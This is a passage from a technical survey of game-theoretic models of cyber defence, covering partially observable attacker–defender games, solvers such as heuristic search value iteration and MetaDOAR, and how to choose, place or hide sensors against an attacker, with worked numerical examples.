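Suppose neither player sees everything. An alarm has sounded, and the operator thinks there is a 47% chance of an intrusion. The attacker doesn't know whether the alarm sounded, so it has to estimate what the operator believes before deciding whether to lie low. The operator's best response then depends on what the attacker thinks the operator believes, and so on without end.

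The players could avoid beliefs by choosing a plan that assigns an action to every possible sequence of observations. But a player with three actions and two possible observations at each step has 3^1023, or about 10^488, such plans in a ten-step game.

If the attacker sees everything, the players avoid an endless regress of beliefs about each other's beliefs. The attacker knows the defender's readings and past actions, so it can calculate the defender's belief about the state. The defender doesn't have to guess what the attacker believes about the state, because the attacker knows the state. The defender's belief then determines the value of the rest of the game. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) adds that the attacker needs only the current state and what the defender knows, so it can forget earlier states and its own past actions.

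### An intruder on one of two machines

A small example shows how the solution method works. An intruder is on one of two machines. At each step it stays or moves to the other machine, while the defender checks one machine. If the defender checks the machine where the intruder ends up, it removes the intruder and the game ends. Otherwise the defender loses 1 and the game continues, with each step counting 0.9 times as much as the one before. The intruder loses 0.5 whenever it moves, and the defender gains that amount because the game is zero-sum.

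After a failed check, the defender knows that the intruder is on the other machine. Let L be the defender's expected loss from a step that begins this way. A failed check then costs M = 1 + 0.9 L in total, including later losses. If the defender checks the intruder's last known machine with probability q, the intruder expects (1 − q)M from staying and qM − 0.5 from moving. The defender does best by making these equal, which gives

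L = (M − 0.5)/2.

Since M itself depends on L, value iteration starts by ignoring the future, which sets M = 1, and then recalculates M and L repeatedly:

| Steps considered | Loss if the defender knows the position | Loss if each machine is equally likely | Chance of checking the last known machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 70% |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.66 | 69% |
| No limit | 0.45 | 0.70 | 68% |

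A defender who begins by checking machine 1 with probability 68% expects to lose 0.45 if the intruder starts there and 0.95 if it starts on machine 2. If the defender believes the intruder starts on machine 1 with probability b, its expected loss is 0.45b + 0.95(1 − b), which is a straight line in b. Every defence strategy has such a line, and the defender picks the strategy whose line is lowest at its current value of b.

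The belief determines the value of the game but not which move is safe for the defender. Although the two machines seem equally worth checking at equilibrium, where the intruder moves half the time, a defender who always checked the last known machine would never catch an intruder who always moved, and would lose 5 instead of 0.45. Horák and colleagues illustrate the same problem with matching pennies, a game in which one player tries to match the other's choice of heads or tails. They therefore add a separate procedure for choosing actions during play, which guarantees the equilibrium value to within a chosen error.

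### Solving larger games

For a general one-sided game, the loss L(b) at belief b satisfies

L(b) = max over π_A, min over π_D of { expected loss now + γ Σ Pr(a_D, o) L(b′) }.

Here π_A gives the attacker's action probabilities in each state, and π_D gives the defender's. The sum runs over the defender's actions a_D and observations o, and γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. The new belief b′ depends on π_A because the defender must predict the attacker's moves to update its belief.

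Calculating every possible line soon becomes impractical. Even a single decision-maker with three actions and two observations could have 3 lines after one pass, 27 after two, 2,187 after three and more than 14 million after four. Horák and colleagues instead adapt heuristic search value iteration, which concentrates on the beliefs that matter for the starting position. It keeps an upper bound on the loss, made from the lines of known defence strategies, and a lower bound, made by interpolating between beliefs it has already examined. Each trial starts at the initial belief and works as follows:

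1. Solve the game for the current step with a linear program, using the upper bound for all later losses. This gives a strategy for the attacker.
2. Find the defender's action and observation that lead to the belief where the gap between the bounds most exceeds the permitted error. The permitted error t steps ahead is ε/γ^t, which grows with t because later losses count for less.
3. Go to that belief and repeat, until the gap is within the permitted error.
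4. Tighten both bounds at every belief visited, on the way out and on the way back.

The trials stop when the gap at the initial belief is at most ε. Horák and colleagues prove that the method converges and use it to solve pursuit, patrol and search games with up to 4,500 states and 120,000 transitions.

#### A honeypot game

Networks exceed those sizes quickly, because any combination of machines may be infected. *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Horák, Bošanský and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who spreads through a network towards a target machine. At each stage, the defender places a honeypot, a trap that detects intruders, on one connection. The attacker knows which machines it has infected, while the defender learns only whether the honeypot detected the attacker. Crossing a honeypot reduces the attacker's payoff more than crossing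 an ordinary connection, and the attacker can then choose a new route.

With n machines, the game has 2^(n−2) + 1 states, which is 513 for 11 machines and 32,769 for 17. On a computer with 32 GB of memory, the original method ran out of memory on half of the 11-machine networks.

The 2019 paper replaces the full belief with each machine's separate probability of infection, which loses information. For example, if two machines each have a 50% chance of infection, the probabilities are the same whether the attacker always holds both or neither, or always holds exactly one. The method assumes whichever possibility is worst for the defender, so it can overestimate the defender's loss but not underestimate it. It solved 17-machine networks with less than 1 GB of memory. The overestimate was at most about 1% on networks of 5 to 10 machines, but the original method could not provide a comparison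 for the larger networks.

#### When neither player sees everything

Newer methods can handle zero-sum games in which both players have partial views. *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (Delage, Dibangoye and colleagues, 2022) extends heuristic search to these games and proves that it gets within any chosen error of the optimum in finite time. *Conservative Policy Iteration For Zero-Sum POSGs* (2026) calculates what one player's current policy guarantees against an opponent who responds optimally, then uses the result to improve the policy. The method stores one set of values at a time instead of a growing collection. Modellers therefore no longer need to assume that the attacker sees everything just to make a game solvable in principle, although the one-sided game is still simpler.

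### What the worst-case assumption guarantees

In a zero-sum game, a defence that caps the loss against an all-seeing attacker guarantees the same cap against any attacker who sees less, because the all-seeing attacker could always copy the less informed one. This argument is closely related to the earlier theorem about better information in zero-sum games.

A defender who plans for this guarantee can spend more on protection than it saves. In the earlier example with one guard and two targets worth 1 and 2, the defender's lowest expected loss is 2/3 if the attacker knows which target is which. An attacker who can't tell them apart picks one at random, so keeping the guard at the more valuable target cuts the expected loss to 1/2. Suppose a second guard would protect both targets completely and cost 0.6. A defender who assumes the attacker sees everything would hire the second guard to save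 about 0.67, but against the less informed attacker this saves only 0.5.

#### When the payoffs are not opposed

If the game isn't zero-sum, an attacker who sees everything may do less harm than one who sees less. Suppose one machine holds data, and if the attacker breaks into it, the attacker gains 1 and the defender loses 1. Another machine controls a chemical process, and if the attacker breaks into that one, the attacker gains nothing but the defender loses 10. An attacker who can tell the machines apart takes the data, so the defender loses 1. If the attacker can't tell them apart and picks one at random, the defender loses 5.5 on average.

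The defender could restore the guarantee by solving the game as if the attacker wanted only to cause the defender losses. But it would then plan mainly for an attack on the process controller, which an informed attacker of this kind does not want to carry out.

#### When the sensors are worse than the model

The guarantee also depends on the defender's own observation model. In the two-machine game, suppose a check finds the intruder only 80% of the time, but the defender believes checks never fail. When a check finds nothing, the defender always concludes that the intruder is on the other machine, and is sometimes wrong. An attacker who knows this can raise the expected loss from 0.45 to 0.88. A defender who knew the check was less reliable would also be worse off, but would not be relying on a limit of 0.45.

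A defender who is unsure of its sensors' error rates can include that uncertainty in the model. Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, study a single decision-maker with several candidate models, which may assign different error rates to the same sensor. They look for the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. They prove that this problem is a special case of a one-sided game in which an all-seeing opponent called "nature" picks the model at the start, so the same kind of value iteration can solve it. In a security game, the unknown error rate could become part of the state, which the attacker sees and the defender does not.

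Bovy and colleagues warn that some existing robust methods are too cautious for this problem, for example because they let the true model change at every step. A sensor error rate that is unknown but constant is less of a threat than one an opponent can keep changing.

### Simulators in which both sides are partly blind

Other researchers give both players limited views and train strategies by simulation. They can then model larger networks and more realistic actions, but they usually give up guarantees about the result.

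#### CyGym

In CyGym, the defender can't see which devices are compromised, and the attacker has to scout for configurations. Lanier and Vorobeychik also include a detector that gives each device an anomaly score visible only to the defender. Keeping an exact belief about the whole network would be impractical, so each player's policy responds to a limited history of observations.

The training method is based on the double oracle algorithm. It starts with a few policies for each player and finds an equilibrium of the small game in which these are the only choices. It then uses reinforcement learning to search for a better response to each side's equilibrium strategy, adds the new policies to the small game, and repeats.

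The test case imitates Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign that US agencies say has been compromising American infrastructure since at least mid-2021. An intruder with that much time can map a network thoroughly, so a limited view is more plausible for the early part of such an attack than for the later part. The simulation has ten devices and 30 steps, and 40% of the active devices are already compromised at the start. Against the trained attacker, three of the defences gave these average payoffs:

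| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trained policy | −14.7 | 1,328 |
| No defence | −38.4 | 1,274 |
| Scan every 7 days, reset everything every 30 days | −442.2 | 840 |

The fixed schedule reduced the attacker's payoff the most but was by far the worst for the defender, who loses completed work when devices are reset. The trained policy was best for the defender, even though the attacker gained slightly more than with no defence. The game is far from zero-sum, so the worst-case guarantee for zero-sum games doesn't apply.

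In some runs, Lanier and Vorobeychik told the defender which zero-day exploit the attacker held. This changed what the defender knew about the attacker's options but left its sensors the same. The defender did better in every setting they tested, and the benefit was larger when there were fewer possible exploits.

The defender also decides how often to scan, so how much it observes depends on the other settings. It scanned less when defensive actions cost more, when interrupted work was more valuable and when the network was larger. In the largest networks, a single scan covered too few of the possible attack paths to justify its cost.

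#### A solver for larger networks

In 2026, Lanier and Vorobeychik published MetaDOAR, a faster version of this method. It scores every device and then considers actions on only a few. With the settings in their experiments, it considers four devices in a network of 10,000. It also stores earlier evaluations to avoid repeating them.

MetaDOAR had the highest average payoff per device at all five network sizes tested, from 10 to 10,000 devices. At 1,000 devices, it scored 0.140 and the best alternative scored 0.070. At 10,000 devices, the scores were 0.010 and 0.007. The results come from only two training runs per method, and at ten devices the lead was much smaller than the variation between runs.

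It is also unclear what a high score means for the defender. The paper describes the game as zero-sum but reports an average of the attacker's and defender's payoffs, which would always be zero in a zero-sum game. The positive scores suggest that the simulation kept CyGym's general-sum payoffs. If so, the average could rise because the attacker did better.

The paper bounds the loss from ignoring most devices. If the omitted actions would have improved the result by at most Δ in any state, the total loss is at most Δ/(1 − γ). The experiments use γ = 0.99, so the bound is 100Δ. The proof assumes that a player can work out everything relevant about the true state from its observations, so it does not cover the partial views that the simulator was built to include. The experiments keep the observation model fixed.

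#### A defender trained in the CAGE environments

*Ask the Expert* (October 2026) trains its defender, which sees only partial alerts, in two of the public CAGE test environments. Each has 13 machines and runs for 100 steps. During training, a language model occasionally suggests how to treat machines that have just been compromised, and the defender gets a small bonus for choosing a suggested action. After training, the defender doesn't use the language model.

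The attacker follows one of two fixed scripts. One heads straight for the operational server, as if it already knew the layout, while the other searches each part of the network in turn. The table gives the defender's final scores, where numbers closer to zero are better, alongside those of the same learning method without advice:

| Environment | Attacker | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
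| CAGE 1 | Direct | −22.3 | −25.9 |
| CAGE 1 | Searching | −9.7 | −27.7 |
| CAGE 2 | Direct | −17.9 | −21.5 |
| CAGE 2 | Searching | −28.6 | −30.4 |

With advice, the direct attacker did more damage in the first environment and the searching attacker did more in the second. The two attacker scripts differ in behaviour as well as apparent knowledge, so these scores can't isolate the effect of knowledge.

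The paper also treats a breakdown of the defender's score as visible to the defender during training. The program extracts lists of compromised machines from this breakdown for the language model, but a real operator gets no running score that identifies compromised machines. The finished defender doesn't need the breakdown, but training it on a real network would require a substitute.

The study doesn't vary the defender's sensors or let the attackers adapt. Galinkin and colleagues varied what the attacker knew, but their defender followed a fixed rule. A direct test would be to change one player's observations in a simulator such as CyGym and retrain both players after each change.

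## Choosing what the defender observes

Someone has to decide which meters a control room gets and how finely they report. Backhaus and colleagues suggested treating observation sets as design variables, although they kept theirs fixed. The resulting problem has two levels. At the outer level, a designer chooses an observation model O_D for the defender that fits the budget. At the inner level, the defender and attacker adapt to that choice and reach an equilibrium, which gives the defender a payoff V(O_D). The designer's problem is to

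maximise V(O_D) subject to cost(O_D) ≤ budget.

In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium gives the same V(O_D). A general-sum game can have several equilibria with different payoffs, so the designer must also decide which one to plan for.

Each candidate set of sensors creates a new game, so the search is slow. Choosing 5 sensors out of 20 means comparing 15,504 games. A designer might hope to avoid this by looking at where past attacks did the most damage, but that can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose one guard watches three gates, where a break-in costs the defender 3, 2 or 1 and gains the attacker the same amount. At equilibrium, the guard spends 60% of the time at the first gate and 40% at the second. The attacker tries the first gate 40% of the time and the second 60%, and the average loss is 1.2. The designer can afford one camera, which lets the defender stop every attack at the gate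 it covers:

| Gate with the camera | Expected loss if nobody changes strategy | Expected loss once both players adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Worth 3 | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| Worth 2 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| Worth 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |

The camera does more good at the gate worth 3, even though past losses were greatest at the gate worth 2. The attacker would avoid the gate with the camera, so placing it at the gate worth 3 leaves the guard to protect only the two less valuable gates. If the camera were at the gate worth 2, the guard would have to protect the gates worth 3 and 1.

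### How sensors work in combination

The value of a sensor also depends on which other sensors the defender has. Zvizdenco, Bosquetti and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains*, give the example of a corridor with seven places and the exit in the middle. A walker starts at random in one of the other six places. A sensor tells the walker its exact position when it stands there. Everywhere else the walker sees nothing and, having no memory, steps left with some fixed probability and otherwise steps right. The table gives the average number of steps to the exit if the walker uses the best probability:

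| Places with sensors | Average steps |
|---|---|
| None | 9.33 |
| One step left of the exit | 5.96 |
| Two steps left of the exit | 5.62 |
| Three steps left and three steps right | 7.33 |
| Two steps left and two steps right | 4.33 |
| One and two steps left | 3.22 |
| One, two and three steps left | 2.00 |

(The paper reports the best and worst pairs and the set of three. The other rows follow from the same rules.)

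Placing two sensors on the same side of the exit is better than placing one two steps away on each side, because a walker that sees nothing is then probably on the side without sensors. With sensors one and two steps to the left of the exit, the walker's best rule is to go left about 80% of the time when it sees nothing. A designer who ranked sensors by their individual value would instead choose the two that are two steps away, because a single sensor is better there than one step from the exit.

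These figures depend heavily on the walker having no memory. A walker that can count could take up to three steps left and then, if it hasn't reached the exit, walk right until it does. This takes 4 steps on average without any sensors, fewer than the memoryless walker takes with a sensor two steps away on each side.

### The optimal observability problem

In *What should be observed for optimal reward in POMDPs?*, Konsta, Lluch Lafuente and Matheja (2024) study how to design observations for a single decision-maker. Given a process with known transition probabilities, they ask whether some map from states to at most B distinct observations lets the decision-maker reach a goal at an expected cost of τ or less. The decision-maker always recognises the goal, which does not count towards B. Choosing the map amounts to designing bins, because it determines which states look alike. Unlike the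 voltage bins discussed earlier, these bins can group any states, not just neighbouring values.

In one example, an agent starts at random on a 3 × 3 grid and walks to the bottom-right corner. An agent that always knows its square needs 2.25 steps on average. An agent with only two observations can match this if one covers the two squares above the goal, where it goes down, and the other covers the remaining squares, where it goes right. The choice of squares matters, since sensors on the top-middle and top-right squares give an average of 2.75.

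#### Two algorithms

Grouping states does no harm if the same action is optimal in all of them. A decision-maker that uses no memory or randomness can therefore match the performance of full observation with one observation for each action in the optimal strategy that uses the fewest different actions. The first algorithm of Konsta and colleagues solves the fully observed process with each subset of the actions and keeps the smallest subset that achieves the optimal cost. For example, an agent that can move in four directions on a grid needs at most four observations, whatever the grid's size.

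The operator in the power-grid game has three moves, so three observations could be enough against an attacker with a fixed policy. The display would in effect show "raise", "leave" or "lower". The equipment behind it would still need to measure whatever determines the best move.

The second algorithm also handles budgets too small to match full observation. It introduces an unknown y(s, o), which is 1 if state s produces observation o and 0 otherwise, and an unknown x(o, a), the probability of taking action a after seeing o. The chance of moving from s to s′ is then

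Σ_o Σ_a y(s, o) × x(o, a) × T(s′ | s, a).

These probabilities determine the expected cost, and a general-purpose solver called Z3 looks for values of the unknowns that meet the threshold.

#### What computers can solve

No algorithm can solve every case of the design problem if strategies may use unlimited memory. To prove this, Konsta and colleagues construct a process in which each action is labelled with an observation, and taking an action with the wrong label leads to infinite cost. Only one map then avoids infinite cost, apart from renaming the observations. An algorithm for the design problem would therefore also determine whether a decision-maker with that map can keep the cost below τ, which no algorithm can do in general.

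The problem becomes solvable if the decision-maker acts only on its current observation. It is NP-complete if each observation always leads to the same action. If the decision-maker can randomise, the problem can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory, although this may take a very long time. With fixed actions and a limit of 15 minutes, the Z3 solver handled grids of up to 576 squares. A program that checked the possible maps one by one solved nothing larger than a line of nine places.

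A looser threshold can make the search harder. For a line of seven places, Z3 took 0.08 seconds with a threshold of 2 and 15 seconds with a threshold of 4.5. With a threshold of 5, it had not finished after 10 minutes.

Zvizdenco and colleagues solve much larger cases. Their method first groups states that have the same set of optimal actions, then tries ways of merging these groups into B observations, most promising first. Their grids have at most eight such groups, so it has at most 966 mergers to test. The method solved a line of 200,001 places and a grid of 160,801 squares when B was large enough to match full observation.

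With one fewer observation in the budget, the largest cases the method solved were a 49-square grid and a maze 25 columns wide. Designers with tight budgets face this harder version of the problem. The method can also miss a solution because it never separates two states that have the same optimal actions. A different method, which chooses individual location sensors, solved a case with 15,001 places on a line, again with enough sensors to match full observation.

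None of these problems includes an adversary. A designer could build an attacker's current strategy into the transition probabilities, but the attacker might change strategy after learning how the display works. The rule for grouping states also assumes that each state has a best action, which isn't true in games like the two-gate game, where the defender has to randomise.

### Placing sensors against an attacker

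Pirani, Nekouei and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-theoretic Framework for Security-aware Sensor Placement Problem in Networked Control Systems*, treat sensor placement as a zero-sum game between an attacker and a detector. The detector's equilibrium strategy gives the best sensor locations. If there is no Nash equilibrium, the paper uses a Stackelberg equilibrium with the detector as leader.

In *A Single-Adversary-Single-Detector Zero-Sum Game in Networked Control Systems*, by Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev (2022), the detector monitors one node of a network, the attacker tampers with one node, and both may randomise. The payoff is the output-to-output gain, the largest disturbance that an attack can cause at a protected node while the disturbance at the monitored node stays within a limit.

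A network of three nodes, each linked to the other two, shows how this works. Let x_i be node i's deviation from normal. Each deviation shrinks by itself and is also pulled towards the other two:

dx_i/dt = −x_i + Σ_j (x_j − x_i).

The defender wants to protect node 3. The attacker adds an input at node 1 or node 2, and the detector monitors one of these two. An attack on node 1 moves nodes 2 and 3 equally, so a detector at node 2 lets the attacker disturb node 3 up to the full limit. Node 1 moves at least twice as much as node 3, so a detector there halves the possible disturbance. The gain uses squared deviations, so it is 1 if the detector monitors the unattacked node and 1/4 if it monitors the attacked node. By monitoring each node half the time, the defender reduces the expected gain to 0.625. If the attacker could see which node the detector was monitoring, the gain would be 1.

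Some placements provide no protection. If nodes 1 and 2 were connected only through node 3, a rapid oscillation at node 1 would mostly die out between node 3 and node 2. The attacker could oscillate faster to make the disturbance at node 3 as large as it liked without exceeding the limit at node 2. The gain would be infinite, so Nguyen and colleagues identify the monitoring positions that keep it finite.

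The calculation assumes that both players know the network exactly. Nguyen, Anand and Teixeira (2022) drop this assumption in *A Zero-Sum Game Framework for Optimal Sensor Placement*. They measure the attack's impact by its value-at-risk, a level that the impact exceeds only with a small chosen probability, and estimate this level from random samples of the possible systems.

The links between nodes can matter as well as the sensors. Pirani and colleagues applied their game to vehicles travelling in a line and found that, with the best sensor placement, two-way connections were more secure than one-way ones.

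### Sensors that the attacker can silence

A good set of sensors may become useless if the attacker can block one of them. *Synthesizing Attack-Aware Control and Active Sensing Strategies Under Reactive Sensor Attacks* (Udupa, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2022) studies a defender who chooses which sensors to query at each step while trying to reach a goal. The attacker sees the true state and the query before deciding what to block, and the defender can tell which sensors are blocked.

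In their example, the defender's first move leads at random to one of four states, which call for different actions. The defender can query one of three pairs from the sensors A, B, C and E, and any of these pairs distinguishes all four states if both sensors work. The table shows whether the defender can still be certain of eventually reaching the goal:

| Sensors queried | No blocking | Attacker can block B or E | Attacker can block any one sensor |
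|---|---|---|---|
| B and E | yes | no | no |
| A and B | yes | yes | no |
| A and C | yes | yes | no |

A designer who ignored the attacker would consider the three pairs equally good. If the attacker can block E, the defender may be unable to distinguish a state where an action succeeds from one where the same action fails. Pairing B with A avoids this, even though the attacker can still block B.

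#### The sensor-reveal game

In *Sensor-Reveal Games*, Hespanha and Garagić let the attacker choose which sensor the defender gets data from. In one of their examples, a fishing vessel can switch off its transponder, leaving the authorities with only satellite images. But this also makes it harder for rescuers to find the vessel if it gets into trouble.

The attacker chooses a sensor and decides whether to do something illegal, without knowing what the sensor will report. The defender then decides whether to raise an alarm. Let f be the sensor's false-alarm rate and m the rate at which it misses illegal activity. A false alarm costs the defender A and a miss costs it B. The attacker gains R from the illegal activity, loses C if caught, and gains F if the defender accuses it falsely. If C(1 − m) + Ff is at least R, the attacker breaks the law with probability

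Af / (Af + B(1 − m)),

and its expected payoff, before any cost of hiding, is

FRf / (C(1 − m) + Ff).

The paper's simulation uses A = 1.5, B = 1, R = 1.1, C = 1 and F = 2, with a sensor for which f = 0.2 and m = 0.1. The table treats this as the transponder and adds two other sensors for comparison:

| What the defender sees | f | m | Chance of illegal fishing | Vessel's payoff | Defender's cost |
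|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images only | 0.4 | 0.4 | 50% | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Transponder as well | 0.2 | 0.1 | 25% | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Transponder with better analysis | 0.1 | 0.05 | 14% | 0.19 | 0.14 |

Switching off the ordinary transponder would raise the vessel's payoff by 0.29, before subtracting the cost of switching off. If that cost is 0.35, the vessel leaves the transponder on and the defender's cost is 0.25. If the designer pays for better analysis of the signals, the gain from switching off rises to 0.44, so the vessel switches off the transponder and the defender's cost rises to 0.50. The defender's cost would have fallen to 0.14 if the transponder had stayed on. The better analysis is therefore worth buying only if the designer can also raise the cost of switching off above 0.44.

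In this model, the vessel has a reason to hide only because it benefits from false accusations. At equilibrium, its expected payoff is the same whether it breaks the law or obeys it, and a law-abiding vessel gains only when the defender falsely accuses it. If that gain, F, were 0, the vessel's expected payoff would be 0 with any sensor, so it would gain nothing by switching one off.

Hespanha and Garagić show that a defender who doesn't know a vessel's payoffs can still learn a good strategy by counting how often the vessel breaks the law when each sensor is in use and responding to those frequencies. If both players learn this way, their strategies converge to an equilibrium. The method requires the defender to find out afterwards what the vessel did.

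### Paying for readings that the attacker can jam

In *Cross-Layer Coordinated Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Huang, Xiong and Zhu (2020), the defender decides at each step whether to take a reading of a physical process. The attacker can disturb the process directly and can also jam the reading. Taking a reading and jamming it each have a cost. If the reading gets through, both players see it. The game is zero-sum. It is also linear-quadratic, meaning the process changes linearly and the costs depend on squared deviations and squared control efforts.

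Suppose a reading would reduce the defender's expected future cost by 10, and the attacker sees the defender's request before deciding whether to jam:

| Cost of a reading | Cost of jamming | What happens | Defender's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | The defender requests the reading and receives it | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | The defender requests the reading and the attacker jams it | 3 |
| 6 | 5 | The defender does not request the reading | 0 |

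In the last case, the defender doesn't buy a reading worth more than its price because the attacker would jam it. In the second case, the defender pays for a reading it knows it won't receive, because jamming costs the attacker 5, which is the defender's gain in a zero-sum game. A real operator would probably benefit little from the attacker's expenses.

If the attacker had to decide whether to jam without seeing the request, both players would randomise in the second case. The defender would request the reading half the time, and the attacker would jam 80% of the time. The defender's gain would rise from 3 to 4.

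#### When a free reading does harm

The defender may also decline a reading that is free and that nobody would jam. The reason is that the attacker sees it too. Consider a single step in which the process has deviated by x, which is as likely to be positive as negative. The defender applies a correction u_D and the attacker a disturbance u_A, and the defender's cost is

(x + u_D + u_A)² + 10 u_D² − 5 u_A².

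If the average of x² is 1, the defender's expected cost at equilibrium is:

| Who sees x | Defender's expected cost |
|---|---|
| Neither player | 1.00 |
| Only the defender | 0.91 |
| Only the attacker | 1.25 |
| Both players | 1.11 |

A private reading helps the defender, as it must in a zero-sum game, but a shared reading hurts the defender here. The attacker can act on it too, and the attacker's effort is penalized half as much as the defender's. More generally, in a one-dimensional process that both players can push equally well, a shared reading harms the defender whenever the attacker's effort is penalized less than the defender's.

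Huang and colleagues illustrate this with a 30-step simulation in which readings add no cost. The defender skips some readings when the attacker's cost coefficient is 0.9 and takes all of them when it is 1.5. But the first case violates a condition their solution requires. A large disturbance u costs the attacker 0.9u² but adds about u² to the defender's cost at the next step alone, so the attacker could gain without limit by increasing u. The one-step example above satisfies the condition, so the effect does not depend on this error.

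Their simulations also suggest that, when jamming is too expensive to use, the defender buys more readings as the noise increases, because extra readings make up for the errors. The defender buys fewer once the readings become too noisy to be useful.

*Assets Defending Differential Games with Partial Information and Selected Observations* (Huang, Chen and Zhu, 2021) studies a related game in which readings are private. An attacker approaches a moving asset while a defender tries to intercept the attacker. Each player knows its own position and the asset's path, and can take a penalty to see the other's position. Huang, Chen and Zhu prove that each player can choose when to look without considering when the other will look, which would not be possible in the jamming game.

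### Extra points of attack and extra work for operators

Every new sensor adds a device to the network and more information for operators to handle. The theorem that better information cannot hurt a player in a zero-sum game applies only when nothing changes except what that player sees. A new sensor may also change what the attacker sees, if both players share its readings, or what the attacker can do, for example by providing a way into the network.

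Huang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Games for Secure and Resilient Control System Design*, warn that the number of ways to attack control systems is growing exponentially. In one of their examples, an intruder used a vehicle's cellular connection to take control of parts ranging from the wipers to the brakes. The case shows that added connections can be dangerous, but not how risky a typical sensor is. A designer who has an estimate of that risk can weigh it against the sensor's benefit. If a sensor raises the defender's payoff by 0.10 and a break-in through it would lower the payoff by 10, the sensor is worth installing only if it raises the chance of a break-in by less than one percentage point.

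The extra work for operators depends partly on how the system combines the readings. Suppose the operator in the earlier threshold example gets four independent estimates of the generator setting q3 each minute instead of one. The same four estimates can feed separate alarms or a single one:

| Alarm system | Minutes with a false alarm | Missed attacks, per minute |
|---|---|---|
| A separate alarm for each estimate, with a threshold of 0.4 | 17%, or about 240 a day | 6% |
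| One alarm for the average, with a threshold of 0.2 | 4.5%, or about 65 a day | 4.5% |

The single alarm is better on both counts and gives the operator less to watch.

There is less evidence about how people cope with too much information in these games. The defenders in Frost and colleagues' capture-the-flag study did better when they saw less, but they were simulated players following a fixed rule. The budget B in the optimal observability problem is a simple way to model limited attention, because it caps the number of different displays an operator must recognise. A display that showed only "raise", "leave" or "lower" would be easy to follow, but the operator could not notice an attack that the display's designer had not foreseen.

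## Limiting what the attacker can learn

The designer of a control system can choose which readings the operator gets but has only partial influence over what the attacker learns. The attacker decides what to scan, can bring its own instruments and can work out some of what it doesn't see. In the power-grid game, for example, blocking access to the V2 meter wouldn't stop an attacker from learning V2 if it could calculate the value from its other readings.

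The designer can still make observation harder or less useful. In the earlier example with one guard and two targets worth 1 and 2, seeing the guard raises the attacker's expected gain from 2/3 to 4/3 if the guard keeps to the equilibrium mix. The attacker will therefore look unless the effort or risk of looking outweighs this increase of 2/3. A screen that adds enough effort or risk to outweigh it works as well as perfect concealment.

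### Detectors on an attack graph

In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers*, Kouam and Rass ask how a defender should place detectors depending on how much the attacker knows about their locations. Their attack graph maps the routes through a network, each of which ends at a critical asset. Each node is a vulnerability or a foothold, and each link is an exploit that leads from one node to the next.

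The intruder is already inside the network, but the defender doesn't know where and treats every node except the targets as equally likely. The defender puts detectors on a fixed number of nodes and returns at random times, and the intruder moves between visits. A detector always catches an intruder who enters its node. In the experiments, the intruder averages two moves per unit of time and the defender averages one return, so the intruder's chance of completing n moves before the defender returns is (2/3)^n, or 44% for two moves and 13% for five.

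The attacker's knowledge changes the problem that the defender has to solve:

| What the attacker knows | How it picks a route | What the defender does |
|---|---|---|
| Where the detectors are | Takes the best unguarded route | Makes the best remaining route as poor as possible |
| A belief about where they are | Weighs each route by its apparent risk | Minimises the attacker's average success over the beliefs it may hold |
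| Nothing | Treats every node as equally likely to be guarded | Predicts the route and guards it |

The "blind" attacker in the last row is also naive, because it doesn't consider where a sensible defender would put the detectors. If any node might hold a detector, each extra step adds risk and delay, so this attacker takes the shortest route. Some of the defender's advantage therefore comes from predicting a simple opponent, and would disappear against an attacker who worked out the equilibrium.

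In the middle row, the defender may have shaped the attacker's belief by planting clues, such as misleading traces of a configuration. The defender doesn't know the exact belief but knows the distribution it comes from, and tests each placement against a random sample of beliefs. The paper's bound shows that 738 samples are enough to estimate a placement's average result to within 0.05 with 95% confidence. Kouam and Rass prove that the placement chosen this way does at least as well on average as one designed for an attacker who sees everything. The guarantee holds only if the defender is right about the distribution of beliefs.

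#### What fixed placements cost

The defender in this model never randomises. Kouam and Rass argue that network operators need clear instructions and often find random responses hard to carry out. But the restriction makes visibility look more harmful to the defender than it has to be, as their small example shows.

An intruder can reach the target through node B or node C, with an 80% chance of arriving in time, or by a longer route with a 35% chance. The defender has one detector:

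| What the attacker knows | Defender's placement | Attacker's chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's position | Any node | 0.80 |
| Only the probabilities | B or C, half the time each | 0.40 |
| A false clue that C is the likelier place | B | 0 |

If the attacker sees the detector, the detector is useless, because one short route is always open. The second row is not in the paper. It shows that an attacker who knows the defender's whole plan, but not today's draw, does only half as well. With fixed placements, learning the plan and seeing the detector are the same thing. (In the paper's version of the last row, the attacker goes through the node it thinks is more likely to be guarded, so B and C need to change places.)

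#### Two robots and a test network

The paper applies the method to three attack graphs. The first describes MARA, a modular robot arm, and has 9 nodes. The best placements put detectors close to the targets and did better than guarding the shortest route or choosing nodes at random.

The second graph, for the MiR100 mobile warehouse robot, has 16 nodes and few alternative routes. One node lies on every route from one of the entry points to three of the four targets. The best placement was the same for all three kinds of attacker, so hiding the detectors would not have helped the defender. When the defender used five detectors in this placement, the attacker succeeded 2.5% of the time, compared with 16.7% when the defender guarded the shortest routes.

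Unguard, a deliberately vulnerable web application, has 33 nodes and four largely separate lines of attack. Here the best placement did depend on what the attacker knew. With good planning, the attacker's chance of success fell from about 37.5% with one detector to 9% with five, while the rule of thumb of guarding the shortest route left it at 27.5%. The most valuable nodes were those shared by several lines of attack, such as a database on two of them. These figures compare ways of placing detectors, so they don't measure how much secrecy itself helps.

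An AI tool built the Unguard graph by probing the application. According to the paper, different agents produce different graphs, so a real attacker may know a route that the defender's graph omits.

### Hiding a sensor until it matters

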